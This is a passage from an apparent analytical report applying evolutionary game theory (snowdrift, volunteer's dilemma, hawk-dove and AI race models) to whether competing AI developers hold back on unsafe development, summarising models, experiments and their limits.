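Biologists call a behavior spiteful if it harms the individual that does it but harms others more. Souza and colleagues credit W. D. Hamilton with first describing the effect in 1970. The last restrainer's switch is spiteful in this sense because it lowers that developer's payoff by 0.5 and each rival's by 1. Spite can spread by copying because players copy those who do better than others, even if everyone is doing badly.

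Konrad and Morath (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*, explain why restraint is at a disadvantage when the whole population is one group. If a player's restraint decides the outcome, they gain the benefit minus the cost, while everyone else gains the full benefit. If someone else's restraint would have secured the benefit anyway, the player only bears the cost. Restraint doesn't improve the player's payoff relative to the others in either case.

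In a larger population, a restrainer helps only the N − 1 other players in its group, so most of the players it compares payoffs with get nothing from its restraint. The lone-restrainer test compares the restrainer's gain, b − c, with the average benefit it gives a rival, b(N − 1)/(Z − 1). Restraint therefore spreads less easily by copying when a developer protects more of its rivals.

Souza and colleagues apply this to an Amish community building a church. Everyone is expected to help and can use the church, so the group is the whole population, and their model therefore predicts that spite will undermine the work. They note that communities often enforce participation in such projects. Enforcement changes the payoffs, so the community is then playing a different game.

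### When several restrainers are needed

In the version of the game that requires at least M restrainers, Souza and colleagues compared groups of 10, 20 and 40 in a population of 50, with M = 5 and a benefit five times the total cost, so r = 0.2. Their equations give the following results, with the infinite-population mix for comparison.

| Group size (N) | Restrainers earn more when their number is | Stable share of restrainers, Z = 50 | Stable share, infinite population |
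|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 to 36 | 73% | 78% |
| 20 | 6 to 18 | 38% | 44% |
| 40 | 5 to 7 | 15% | 24% |

The stable share falls in both columns as groups get larger, but it falls further in the finite population, and the gap widens as group size approaches population size. In groups of 40, restraint has an advantage only if there are five, six or seven restrainers, and losing a few by chance would put the population below the tipping point. In groups of 50, restraint never has an advantage.

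The mix is therefore much more fragile in groups of 40 than in groups of 10. About three players separate it from the tipping point in groups of 40, compared with about 26 in groups of 10.

### Players who choose how much to contribute

The same fraction, (Z − N)/(Z − 1), appears when each player restrains with some probability rather than always or never. *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studies this case for any benefit that rises with the number of restrainers. A higher probability of restraint spreads only if the average extra benefit from one more restrainer, multiplied by this fraction, exceeds the cost of restraining. When the group is the whole population, the fraction is zero, so restraint disappears whatever the shape of the benefit curve.

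Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, let each player contribute any amount X. Everyone in the group receives a benefit B that depends on the total contribution, and each player bears a cost C that depends on its own. In an infinite population, contributions can settle only where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

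B′(NX) = C′(X).

In a finite population, the condition is

[(Z − N)/(Z − 1)] × B′(NX) = C′(X).

A player that contributes slightly more raises its own benefit by B′ but also raises the average rival's by B′(N − 1)/(Z − 1), so only the difference between these gains helps its strategy spread.

Molina and Earn (2024) prove in *Effects of group size and population size on the evolutionary stability* that this difference can eliminate cooperation. In many games where a positive contribution is evolutionarily stable in an infinite population, no positive contribution is stable in a finite one, however large. Contributions then evolve toward zero from any starting point. This happens when the group exceeds a critical proportion of the population, which depends on the population size. The result holds under any selection process, meaning any rule that tends to make strategies with higher payoffs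 more common.

To illustrate the critical proportion, suppose that the first unit of contribution is worth twice its cost to the contributor, that each further unit is worth less, and that the cost per unit never falls. Contributions can then rise from zero only if (Z − N)/(Z − 1) is above one half. This means that groups must be smaller than 55% of a population of 10, or 50.5% of a population of 100, so the largest groups that qualify have five and 50 players. A larger population therefore doesn't help contributions get started if groups grow in proportion.

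If the group size stays fixed while the population grows, the infinite-population forecast becomes more reliable, but not always. In the 2021 paper, Molina and Earn show that the finite population's balance point approaches the infinite one. They also show that, in large enough populations, it is stable under every selection process if

(2N − 1) × B″(NX) < C″(X)

at the infinite population's stable contribution. B″ and C″ measure how fast the marginal benefit and marginal cost rise. The condition holds when extra contributions bring diminishing benefits and their marginal cost does not fall.

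When benefits accelerate, the infinite-population model can locate the balance point almost exactly and still be wrong about whether a small population stays there. In one of Molina and Earn's examples, 200 players meet in groups of five. The infinite model has a stable contribution of 0.2506, and the finite population's balance point is 0.2571. But when they simulated newcomers who contributed slightly more or less than this, the newcomers took over more often than the 1 time in 200 expected from luck alone. Newcomers earn less than the others while they are rare, but they earn more if they become common by chance.

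### How long a mix lasts

The time until chance ends a mix depends strongly on population size. Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations*, studied two-player games in which successful players produce more copies of themselves and each copy replaces a random player. They calculated how long a single newcomer's strategy takes to replace the existing one when it succeeds. If payoffs have no influence, this requires an average of Z(Z − 1) replacements in a population of Z players, or about Z − 1 per player.

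In games with a stable mix, the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with the population size Z, because the population has to drift to a single strategy while payoffs keep pulling it back toward the mix. In games where one strategy always does better, or where each does best when common, the time grows only in proportion to Z ln Z.

The same pattern appears in the shared-cost game with groups of five, r = 0.5 and a selection strength of 10. Starting near the mix, and counting time in chances to copy per player, the expected durations are:

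| Population size | Expected duration of the mix |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 5 |
| 20 | About 430 |
| 30 | About 60,000 |

If developers reconsidered their policies once a year, a mix among ten of them would last about five years, and a mix among twenty would last for centuries. In large populations, each additional player multiplies the duration by about 1.7. With a selection strength (β) of 1, each additional player lengthens it by only about 6%, because players often copy someone who earns less. Forecasting a mix's duration, though not its proportions, therefore requires an estimate of β.

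The time a mix lasts may also start to grow exponentially only at larger population sizes. Antal and Scheuring found that when one strategy has only a very slight advantage while rare, a small population can lose its mix sooner than it would if payoffs had no influence.

*Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) gives a simple rule for whether restrainers or racers are more likely to take over a large but finite population when payoffs only weakly affect who copies whom. If a player's gains from switching to restraint add up to more than zero, one restrainer is more likely to take over a population of racers than one racer is to take over a population of restrainers. If they add up to less than zero, the reverse is true.

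In the shared-cost game with r = 0.5, the gains add up to 0.25 in pairs, 0.08 in groups of three, −0.04 in groups of four and −0.14 in groups of five. When a mix breaks down, everyone therefore tends to end up restraining in pairs and groups of three, and racing in larger groups. In the examples with 20 and 30 players, almost every mix ends with everyone racing.

### What occasional experimentation changes

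If players sometimes try the other strategy regardless of its payoff, neither universal restraint nor universal racing is permanent, because a player who switches can bring back the missing strategy. Whether this restores the mix depends on the result of the lone-restrainer test.

In the shared-cost game with 20 players in groups of five, a single experimenter who restrains in a population of racers easily passes the test. With r = 0.5 and a selection strength of 10, restraint spreads from that player to the level of the mix about 93% of the time. If each player experiments at one in a hundred of its chances to revise, the population has no restrainers only about 1% of the time. With ten players, it has none roughly 70% of the time, because the mix collapses so often. With only five players, it has none about 95% of the time. Experimenters keep appearing, but each soon goes back to racing.

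Rare mistakes have a similar effect. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) analyzes a two-player snowdrift game in which players meet only a few partners. A lone restrainer with m partners earns m(b − c), while a racer who meets it earns b. If the restrainer earns less, the population spends almost all its time with everyone racing as mistakes become rarer. With two partners each, this happens whenever r is above 0.5. Having few partners can therefore have the same effect as a small population.

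Konrad and Morath calculate the long-run outcome of very rare experimentation in the volunteer's dilemma, where each restrainer bears the full cost and the whole population is one group. Players with higher payoffs spread in proportion to those payoffs, a gentler form of selection than copying at β = 10. The population is almost always uniform, but occasionally moves from one extreme to the other. If the only strategies are always to restrain and always to race, the ratio of time spent at universal racing to time spent at universal restraint is

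[b/(b − c)]^(Z − 1).

At r = 0.5, everyone races 67% of the time with two players, 94% with five and 99.8% with ten. If the job is less burdensome, at r = 0.1, the five-player figure falls to 60%. Konrad and Morath also allow strategies in which players restrain with some probability, and find that between any two of these strategies, the one with the lower probability of restraint is more common in the long run.

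Gokhale and Traulsen point out that takeover probabilities are useful only while experimentation is rare. If new experiments begin before earlier ones have spread or died out, each strategy's average share over time is the better measure. Very different behavior can produce the same average. In Konrad and Morath's two-player case, restrainers average 33% of the population because both players restrain about a third of the time and both race for nearly all the rest. There is almost never one restrainer and one racer.

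## Choosing how players learn and whether they settle into fixed roles

The forecast that all five developers will end up racing depends on the assumption that they copy whoever earns more. If each developer instead works out which choice would earn it the most, the same payoffs lead to exactly one restrainer. The learning rule also affects whether the same developer always holds back.

### Best response

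Under *best response*, a player takes the others' choices as given and picks whatever pays it more. In the shared-cost game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, a lone restrainer among five developers keeps restraining, because it gets 0.5 and would get 0 by racing. The other four keep racing, because joining the restrainer would lower a racer's payoff from 1 to 0.75. If two or more developers restrain, any one of them gains by switching to racing, and if nobody restrains, any developer gains by starting. When they reconsider one at a time, the five therefore always end up with one restrainer.

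One restrainer in each group of five is a 20% share, close to the 26% in the infinite-population model. The job always gets done when every group has exactly one restrainer, but at the 26% mix, 22% of groups have none.

However, the outcome depends on when players reconsider. If all five developers start out racing and reconsider at the same time, each sees four racers and decides to restrain. Next time, each sees four restrainers and decides to race. The group keeps switching between everyone restraining and everyone racing for as long as they all reconsider together.

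Best-response learning also removes most of the disadvantage that restrainers have in small populations under imitation. The table shows the stable number of restrainers when groups of five form at random from a larger population.

| Population size (Z) | Imitation | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 1 (20%) |
| 10 | Between 1 and 2 (13%) | 2 (20%) |
| 20 | Between 3 and 4 (19%) | 5 (25%) |
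| No limit | 26% | 26% |

The difference is due to spite, which plays no part when a player compares only its own two options.

### Noisy best response

People make mistakes, and *noisy best response* allows for them. A player who reconsiders chooses restraint with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λ × gain)),

where the gain is the player's own payoff from restraining minus its payoff from racing. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the choice approaches best response. The formula has the same S-shape as the Fermi rule for imitation, but the Fermi rule compares two players' payoffs.

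In a large population, noise pulls the share of restrainers toward one half. For groups of five with r = 0.5, the results are:

| λ | Share of restrainers | Chance that nobody in a group restrains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 47% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 13% |
| 100 | 27% | 21% |
| No noise | 26% | 22% |

Noise pulls the share of restrainers toward one half. The exact mix here is below one half, so noise raises the share and makes failure less likely. Where restrainers give up little and the exact mix is above one half, noise lowers the share and makes failure more likely. This pull could help explain why students in Weesie and Franzen's questionnaire volunteered far more often than predicted when the predicted share was 6% or 13%.

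A single group of five with λ = 10 has exactly one restrainer 83% of the time, more than one 17% of the time, and none about 0.1% of the time. When players instead imitate each other at the same strength and occasionally experiment, the group has no restrainer about 95% of the time.

The role of restrainer can pass from one developer to another. Occasionally a racer restrains by mistake, and either of the two restrainers may then stop restraining. At λ = 10, the role passes to someone else about once for every seven times each developer gets to reconsider. At λ = 20, this happens roughly a tenth as often.

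### Keeping what is good enough

A player can also learn from its own payoff alone. Under *aspiration learning*, it tends to switch strategies if its payoff falls below a level it regards as satisfactory. This takes less information than imitation, which requires knowing rivals' payoffs, or best response, which requires knowing rivals' choices and how they affect one's own payoff.

In the five-developer example, suppose a developer always switches when its payoff is below its aspiration and otherwise stays put. If every developer's aspiration is at most 0.5, any number of restrainers from one to five can last, because every restrainer gets at least 0.5 and every racer gets 1. The outcome then depends on how many restrainers the group started with.

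If developers want a payoff of at least 0.6, a lone restrainer is dissatisfied and quits, but two restrainers get 0.75 each and continue. A group that starts with no restrainers and reconsiders one developer at a time never reaches two. Once one dissatisfied racer starts to restrain, the other four are satisfied and keep racing until the restrainer reconsiders and quits. If the developer who reconsiders is picked at random each time, nobody restrains about one sixth of the time, and each new restrainer is equally likely to be any of the five.

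Du, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, study a less strict version, in which payoffs only influence the chance of switching. They derive a condition for restrainers to outnumber racers on average when that influence is weak. In the shared-cost game, the benefit must exceed the cost by the following factors:

| Group size | Imitation | Aspiration learning |
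|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.28 (r below 0.44) | 6.2 (r below 0.16) |
| 10 | 2.93 (r below 0.34) | 102.3 (r below 0.01) |

The difference is large for groups of ten because players who switch almost at random keep the population close to half restrainers. Restraint then has to be advantageous when half the population already restrains. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine companions race is only 1 in 512 at that point, so racing is almost completely safe. When players imitate each other, the population can pass through every possible share of restrainers, including low shares at which restraint is valuable.

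Du and colleagues calculated average shares for a population of 100 in groups of five and ten, and found that the condition also predicts the result when payoffs matter more. In one of their examples, the benefit is 15 times the cost. According to the table, aspiration learning then produces a majority of restrainers in groups of five but not ten, while imitation favors restrainers in both.

The comparison can reverse when a group needs many restrainers. In another game, groups of ten lose everything unless enough players contribute to a common fund, which is multiplied and shared equally. If seven must contribute, contributors outnumber the rest under imitation only if the multiplier is above 3, but under aspiration learning a multiplier of 0.73 is enough. When half the population contributes, a player's choice has a 16% chance of deciding whether its group reaches seven.

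### Why one side ends up always yielding

In the two-driver game, a population of strangers settles at 2/3 restrainers because players have no cue for which role to take. If the players instead belong to two groups, such as buyers and sellers, and meet only members of the other group, each player can learn what works for someone in its own position.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of restrainers in the two groups. A player's gain from restraint depends on the share in the other group:

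- gain for group 1 = 0.5 − 0.75x₂
- gain for group 2 = 0.5 − 0.75x₁

Both gains are zero when each group has 2/3 restrainers, so the old mix is still an equilibrium. But suppose group 1 is one percentage point above 2/3 and group 2 is one point below. Members of group 1 now meet slightly fewer than 2/3 restrainers, so restraint does slightly better than racing for them, and the share of restrainers in group 1 rises further. Members of group 2 meet slightly more than 2/3, so the share in group 2 falls further. Each change strengthens the other until everyone in group 1 restrains and everyone in group 2 races.

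The replicator equation gives the speed. Write u and v for the two groups' small departures from 2/3. Multiplying each gain by x(1 − x), which is 2/9 at the mix, gives

- du/dt = −v/6
- dv/dt = −u/6

Adding the two lines gives a sum, u + v, that shrinks at a rate of 1/6, and subtracting them gives a difference, u − v, that grows at the same rate. The average share of restrainers therefore moves toward 2/3 at first, while the difference between the two groups' shares doubles about every 4.2 units of time. A single population has only one share, so no such difference can grow, and any departure from 2/3 halves about every 4.2 units.

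The split follows from any rule, not just imitation, that makes the choice with the higher payoff more common within each group. Once one group is above the mix and the other below it, such a rule can only move them further apart.

### The same people in one population and in two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this prediction with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They used a hawk-dove game in which two racers got 0 each and two restrainers got 9 each. When a racer met a restrainer, the racer got 15 and the restrainer got 3. The mixed equilibrium has 2/3 racers.

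Seven of the eight sessions had 12 people and one had 10. They played 20 periods of 120 seconds, could switch choices at any moment, and earned money continuously. Each person's payoff depended on the average choice of everyone else in the session in half of the periods, and only on the opposite group in the other half. Four sessions began with one arrangement and four with the other, and no player knew which was in use. The computer assigned everyone a random choice at the start of each period.

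With one population, the share of racers rose from one half to about 2/3 within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, it also jumped to about 2/3, but then fell about halfway to the 50% that a complete split would produce. By the end of a period, the shares of racers in the two groups differed by 60 percentage points, and the gap was still growing. In the one-population periods, where group membership had no effect on payoffs, the gap was 23 points, close to the 21 that chance alone would produce.

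The split raised players' average earnings but made them less equal. Total earnings reached 77% of the maximum by the end of the two-population periods, compared with 55% in one population, because racers met each other less often. But a complete split pays one side five times as much as the other. Players moved toward it even though universal restraint would have given everyone 9.

The previous split influenced which group yielded. The groups returned to that split about 90% of the time when the random choices at the start of a period clearly favored it, and about half the time when those choices clearly favored the opposite split.

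In one population, where the percentage of racers was stable, Oprea and colleagues found signs that most people specialized, some mostly racing and others mostly restraining. A mix predicted by theory may therefore consist of individuals with fairly settled habits.

### How separate the groups have to be

Most real groups fall somewhere between a single population and two fully separate ones. Chinese and American AI companies, for example, compete both with each other and with rivals at home. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2016) models such cases by giving the other group a weight κ, between 0 and 1, in a player's payoff and the player's own group a weight of 1 − κ.

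Whether roles emerge depends on which weight is larger. An excess of racers in a player's own group makes racing less attractive to that player, which pushes the share back toward the mix. An excess in the other group has the same effect on the player, and that pushes the two groups apart. With the weights included, the difference between the groups changes at a rate proportional to

(2κ − 1) × difference,

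so it shrinks when κ is below 1/2 and grows when κ is above 1/2.

A complete split, in which one group always restrains and the other always races, requires more separation, because the restrainers encounter racing only from the other group, in a fraction κ of their interactions. With the payoffs that Oprea and colleagues used, restraint is better for them than racing only if κ exceeds 2/3. When κ is between 1/2 and 2/3, theory predicts that one group races entirely and the other remains mixed.

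Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of κ with 144 people in six sessions, each with two groups of 12. Everyone played each value for 210 seconds, in an order that varied between sessions. The table compares the percentage-point gap in the share of racers over the last 60 seconds.

| Weight on the other group (κ) | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 13 |
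| 0.6 | 83 | 13 to 65, average 29 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 45 to 95 |
| 1 | 100 | Average 93 |

The results support the main prediction, but roles emerged later and less sharply than the replicator equation implies. At κ = 0.6, only three of the six sessions showed a clear split. Even with fully separate groups, almost 20% of the group expected to yield still raced in several sessions, while nearly everyone in the other group raced. Benndorf and colleagues suggest that some people in the yielding group were trying to reverse the roles. At κ = 0.8, the groups sometimes swapped roles more than once in a session.

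The mixed groups also contained fewer racers than theory predicts. *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk-Dove Game*, by Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez (2017), reports an average of 58% for the three lowest values of κ, compared with a predicted 67%. It shows that noisy best response predicts both this shortfall and the weaker split. Noise moves the mix toward one half and reduces small differences between groups, so roles emerge only when κ is above 1/2.

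However, noise does not explain the size of both effects. Noise alone would lower the share of racers to 58% only if λ were about 0.45, and at that level even two fully separate groups would hardly split. In the experiment, the two groups differed by 93 points. Noisy best response correctly predicts the direction of these errors, but a modeller who estimates λ from a mixed population could badly underestimate how strongly players will divide into roles.

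Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the theory to all symmetric two-player games with two choices and ran experiments with 48 variants. The results largely agreed with the theory, but errors were larger where the predicted pull toward equilibrium was weaker.

For a race between two countries, κ is at least as important as the payoffs. In these models, one country is likely to restrain while the other races only if companies' payoffs depend more on rivals abroad than on rivals at home.

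### When players learn from a few trials

Fixed roles also require players to know fairly accurately which choice has the higher payoff. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) replaces that knowledge with a few trials. A newcomer tries each choice k times, against a different opponent each time, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff.

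Suppose two restrainers get 1 each, two racers get 0 each, and when the choices differ, the racer gets 1.4 and the restrainer gets 0.6. Nearly everyone in group 1 races and nearly everyone in group 2 restrains. With k = 2, a newcomer to group 1 normally finds that racing averages 1.4 and restraint averages 1. But if one of its two racing trials is against a rare racer from group 2, racing averages 0.7, so the newcomer adopts restraint.

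A newcomer to group 2 normally gets 0.6 by restraining and 0 by racing. If one of its racing trials is against a rare restrainer from group 1, racing averages 0.7, and the newcomer adopts it. Each newcomer has two chances to meet such an exception to the usual roles, so the share of exceptions among newcomers to one group is about twice the share in the other group. Exceptions multiply until the roles disappear, and both groups settle at about 42% racers. With five trials of each option, meeting one exception no longer changes which option a newcomer adopts, and the roles survive.

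In an earlier paper, *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022) point out that the screens in the two-group experiments showed people exactly what each choice would pay, which made a split more likely. They predict that people who saw only their own opponent's behavior would, for some payoffs, settle at a mix instead. An AI developer is closer to that situation, because it can try holding back on only a few major models and cannot see what would have happened if it had raced.

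### Five distinct players

Each of five leading developers is in effect a group of one. Its rivals know its name and record, and it can learn that they are counting on it to hold back or that they will never hold back themselves. The algebra for two groups extends to N players, each with its own probability of restraint. If all of them start at the stable mix and one player's probability rises slightly, restraint becomes a little less worthwhile for each of the others. The average returns to the mix, but differences between players grow at 1/(N − 1) times the speed at which the average recovers.

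In the five-player example, if the average moves away from 26%, the gap halves in about 3.5 units of time, while differences between players take about 14 units to double. If a unit is a year, the developers could look like a stable mix of randomizers for decades. Roles form much faster under best response, because the five developers reach one restrainer as soon as the right ones have reconsidered. The learning rule therefore affects whether roles have time to form, even when they would eventually form under each rule.

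In these calculations, each player learns from its own experience. In a two-group model, players can imitate others in their own group, who face the same opponents. A single developer has no such peers, and if it copies a rival in the other role, the argument about spite applies again and the last restrainer stops restraining.

The closest experiment is in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004). Six people repeatedly chose whether to enter a market. Staying out always paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant, $8.20 each to two and $6.20 each to three, so two should enter and four should stay out. The game resembles hawk-dove, with entrants as the racers.

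In another equilibrium, everyone enters with probability 22%. Duffy and Hopkins prove that this equilibrium and all others in which players randomize are unstable under two learning rules that use a player's own payoffs. Under the first rule, players repeat actions that have given them high payoffs, and under the second, they make noisy best responses to what has happened so far. Both rules lead to some players always entering and the others always staying out, apart from occasional mistakes under the noisy rule.

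The experiment had nine sessions of 100 rounds, each with a different group of six. In three sessions, players saw every other player's choice next to an identification number. Two of these groups settled completely into fixed roles, one for the last 46 rounds and the other for the last 15. The third had fixed roles for only seven rounds.

In the other six sessions, people saw either their own payoff alone or the total number of entrants, and they had only begun to approach fixed roles by the end. The average number of entrants was still close to the prediction, so it would not have shown whether roles had formed. Neither learning rule predicts that seeing each player's choices matters. A forecaster should therefore find out whether developers can tell which rivals are holding back, not just how many.

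For a few named players who respond to their own incentives, the modeller should forecast a whole number of restrainers rather than a percentage, and can read that number from the list of gains from switching. A division of roles with n restrainers is stable if the gain from restraint is positive when n − 1 others restrain and negative when n others do. The table applies this test to four of the earlier five-player games.

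| Game | Stable mix in a large population | Chance of failure at the mix | Restrainers once roles settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One restrainer is enough, shared cost of 0.5 | 26% | 22% | 1 |
| One restrainer is enough, each pays 0.5 | 16% | 42% | 1 |
| At least three must restrain, shared cost of 0.5 | 83%, or none | 4% | 3, or none |
| At most one may race, each restrainer pays 0.2 | 94%, or none | 3% | 4, or none |

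Settled roles either get the job done every time or, in the last two games, fail every time because everyone races.

The payoffs do not determine which developers become restrainers. Five identical developers can divide the roles in five ways when one restrainer is enough, and in ten ways when three are needed. Early choices and accidents decide which division they settle into. Where developers differ, as Roussel and colleagues' leading and lagging states do, the differences may be the best guide to who will restrain.

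### What the two-group experiments leave out

The experiments by Oprea and Benndorf show that roles can form between groups of strangers, but they provide weaker evidence about five companies. Each person's payoff depended on the average choice of several others, so nobody could decide the outcome alone, and there was no threshold at which everyone gained or lost at once. Two groups can also divide the roles in only two ways. A person who defied the pattern had little effect on the rest of the group, whereas restraint ends if the only restrainer among five companies defies it.

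The players were also anonymous and could not talk, while companies can make promises and threats, sign agreements and build reputations. The players could try both choices many times within two or three minutes and lost little by being wrong. If the restrained side resists its role, as some people did in these experiments, five developers might spend a long time contesting who should hold back while none of them does.

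Very small groups may behave differently for other reasons. Oprea and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which their co-author Friedman tested eight games, including hawk-dove. Populations with fewer than six players were more likely to behave in ways that standard evolutionary theory does not predict.

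## Evolutionary models of AI races and how people and language models played them

Other researchers have modelled an AI race, and have since had people and language models play a version of it. Unlike the hawk-dove experiments, their model is about technology and includes a prize and a disaster. Its payoffs differ from those of a snowdrift game, so we can learn less from the results about stable mixes of restrainers and racers than we might expect from their subject.

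### The original race model

Most of this work builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two teams compete to dominate a field of AI, which takes W development steps. In each round, a team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c and moves the team forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams split a market benefit b each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize B. An unsafe team may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability p if it always works unsafely. An inspector may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing for that round.

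Restrainers always work safely, racers never do, and *conditional restrainers* start safely and then copy their rival's last move. The players imitate one another by the Fermi rule in a population of 100.

If the prize is much larger than the market benefits, only the prize matters. Each player's average payoff per round, in units of B/W, is then:

| | Against a restrainer | Against a racer |
|---|---|---|
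| Restrainer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Racer | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Racers finish sooner, so they earn s times as much per round if they avoid disaster. Two thresholds follow from the table. Everyone earns more if all restrain than if all race when p is above 1 − 1/s. But p must be above 1 − 1/(3s) for restrainers to be more likely to take over a population of racers than the reverse. For s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where racing spreads although everyone would earn more if all restrained. They conclude that regulation to promote safety helps only in this zone. However, their measure of welfare counts only the players' payoffs, and a regulator who also counted harm to the public would want restraint at lower risk.

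With N teams, the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1/(N × Hₙ × s), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The upper threshold rises from 78% with two teams to 94% with five and 98% with ten, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. More teams widen the dilemma zone because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one racer, who then wins.

If the race is so long that the prize hardly matters, the dilemma can reverse, with restraint spreading even though everyone would earn more by racing. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no inspections, everyone earns more by racing when p is below 50%, but selection favors conditional restrainers over racers when p is above 25%. Han and colleagues argue that policy may then need to encourage risk-taking.

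Two later papers add penalties. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe teams can slow unsafe rivals, but doing so slows them too. If the penalty stops both teams completely, selection favors safety throughout the dilemma zone. When the risk is lower, penalties can also suppress racing that would have made everyone better off. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets teams choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and penalizes only those that sign and break it.

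### A mix that the method cannot show

The short race is not a snowdrift game, because a lone restrainer wins nothing against a racer and would do better to race at any p below 100%. Against another restrainer, restraint is the better choice only if p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% for s = 1.5. Below that level racing is always better, and above it each player does best by matching the other. With more teams, restraint is better only if all the others restrain, as in a moratorium that works only if everyone joins.

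This is because restraint in this model protects only the team that restrains. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a racer's disaster also destroys some or all of its safe rival's earnings. This hardly changed the short race, because a safe team losing to a racer has almost no earnings to destroy. Even in this version, a team's restraint doesn't make its rival's disaster less likely.

The long race is different. With the same numbers and no inspections, two conditional restrainers earn 1 each per round. A conditional restrainer who meets a racer soon starts racing too, but it stays slightly behind, and the payoffs expose only the winner to disaster, so it earns 2. A racer earns 2(1 − p) against either of them. The gain from being a conditional restrainer instead of a racer is therefore

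- 2p against a racer
- 2p − 1 against a conditional restrainer.

For any p between 0 and 50%, the first is positive and the second negative, so the game passes the snowdrift test. In a large population, the stable share of conditional restrainers is 2p, so at p = 30%, 60% of players are conditional restrainers and 40% are racers. Players who always restrain cannot disrupt this mix, because they earn less than conditional restrainers whenever they meet a racer. Conditional restrainers work safely only with each other, so safe work occurs in only 36% of pairs.

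Han and colleagues do not report this mix, although it follows from their payoffs. Their method assumes that players experiment so rarely that one strategy takes over the whole population before anyone tries another. Everyone therefore plays the same strategy in every state they calculate, as in almost every state of Konrad and Morath's model. If such a model predicts 60% safe play among five developers, it means that all five hold back 60% of the time and none do otherwise, not that three of the five hold back.

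### Keeping to ethical principles

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), the question is whether AI researchers will keep to voluntary ethical principles. The model has a population of 100, divided into groups such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1, and keeping to the principles costs c. If too few members of a group do so, everyone in it loses a fraction m of their endowment with probability r. The gain from restraint is

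gain(x) = rm × (probability that the group is exactly one restrainer short) − c.

This is the threshold game in which every restrainer bears the full cost, and the benefit is the expected loss, rm. The number of restrainers required is a fixed proportion of the group, so a stable mix of restrainers and racers is possible in small groups but not in large ones.

LaCroix and Mohseni let players experiment 10% of the time and track every possible number of restrainers, so their method can show mixes of restrainers and racers. In some cases the population spends most of its time near the mix. In others the mix is stable, but the population keeps returning by chance to a state in which almost nobody restrains.

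They recommend keeping the burden of restraint low, informing people accurately about the risks, and seeking agreement in small groups. The last recommendation suits norms that each laboratory can adopt for its own benefit. It does not apply to a shared catastrophe, because five companies that can each cause one are still a group of five even if they sign separate agreements.

### How 340 people played

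Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the race on people recruited online and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. They played in pairs, each acting as a company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 unit per round, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. When their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

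A winner could lose everything it had earned in the race, with a probability equal to the fraction of rounds it had played unsafely multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who finished behind faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time under both caps. The researchers also expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict how often they played unsafely, but found that these attitudes, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict it.

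The 10% cap was added later, after a revised model predicted that a low cap would make a clearer difference. People with this cap did play unsafely more often, 64% of the time. But they were recruited separately, which makes the comparison with the other groups weaker. About 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the players with the 60% and 90% caps. The differences between caps are not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

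The other findings came from exploring the data afterwards. The strongest was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This pattern may partly reflect lasting differences between pairs, some of which raced throughout. In a regression that gives each pair its own overall tendency, the estimated link with the rival's previous choice falls by more than half for players who had just played safely themselves, and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

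The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is more fragile than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this effect is not significant without an adjustment for the player's first move (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, with players who were ahead racing slightly more. Averaged over all histories, the regressions show no reliable link between being behind and playing unsafely.

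### What the evolutionary model explains

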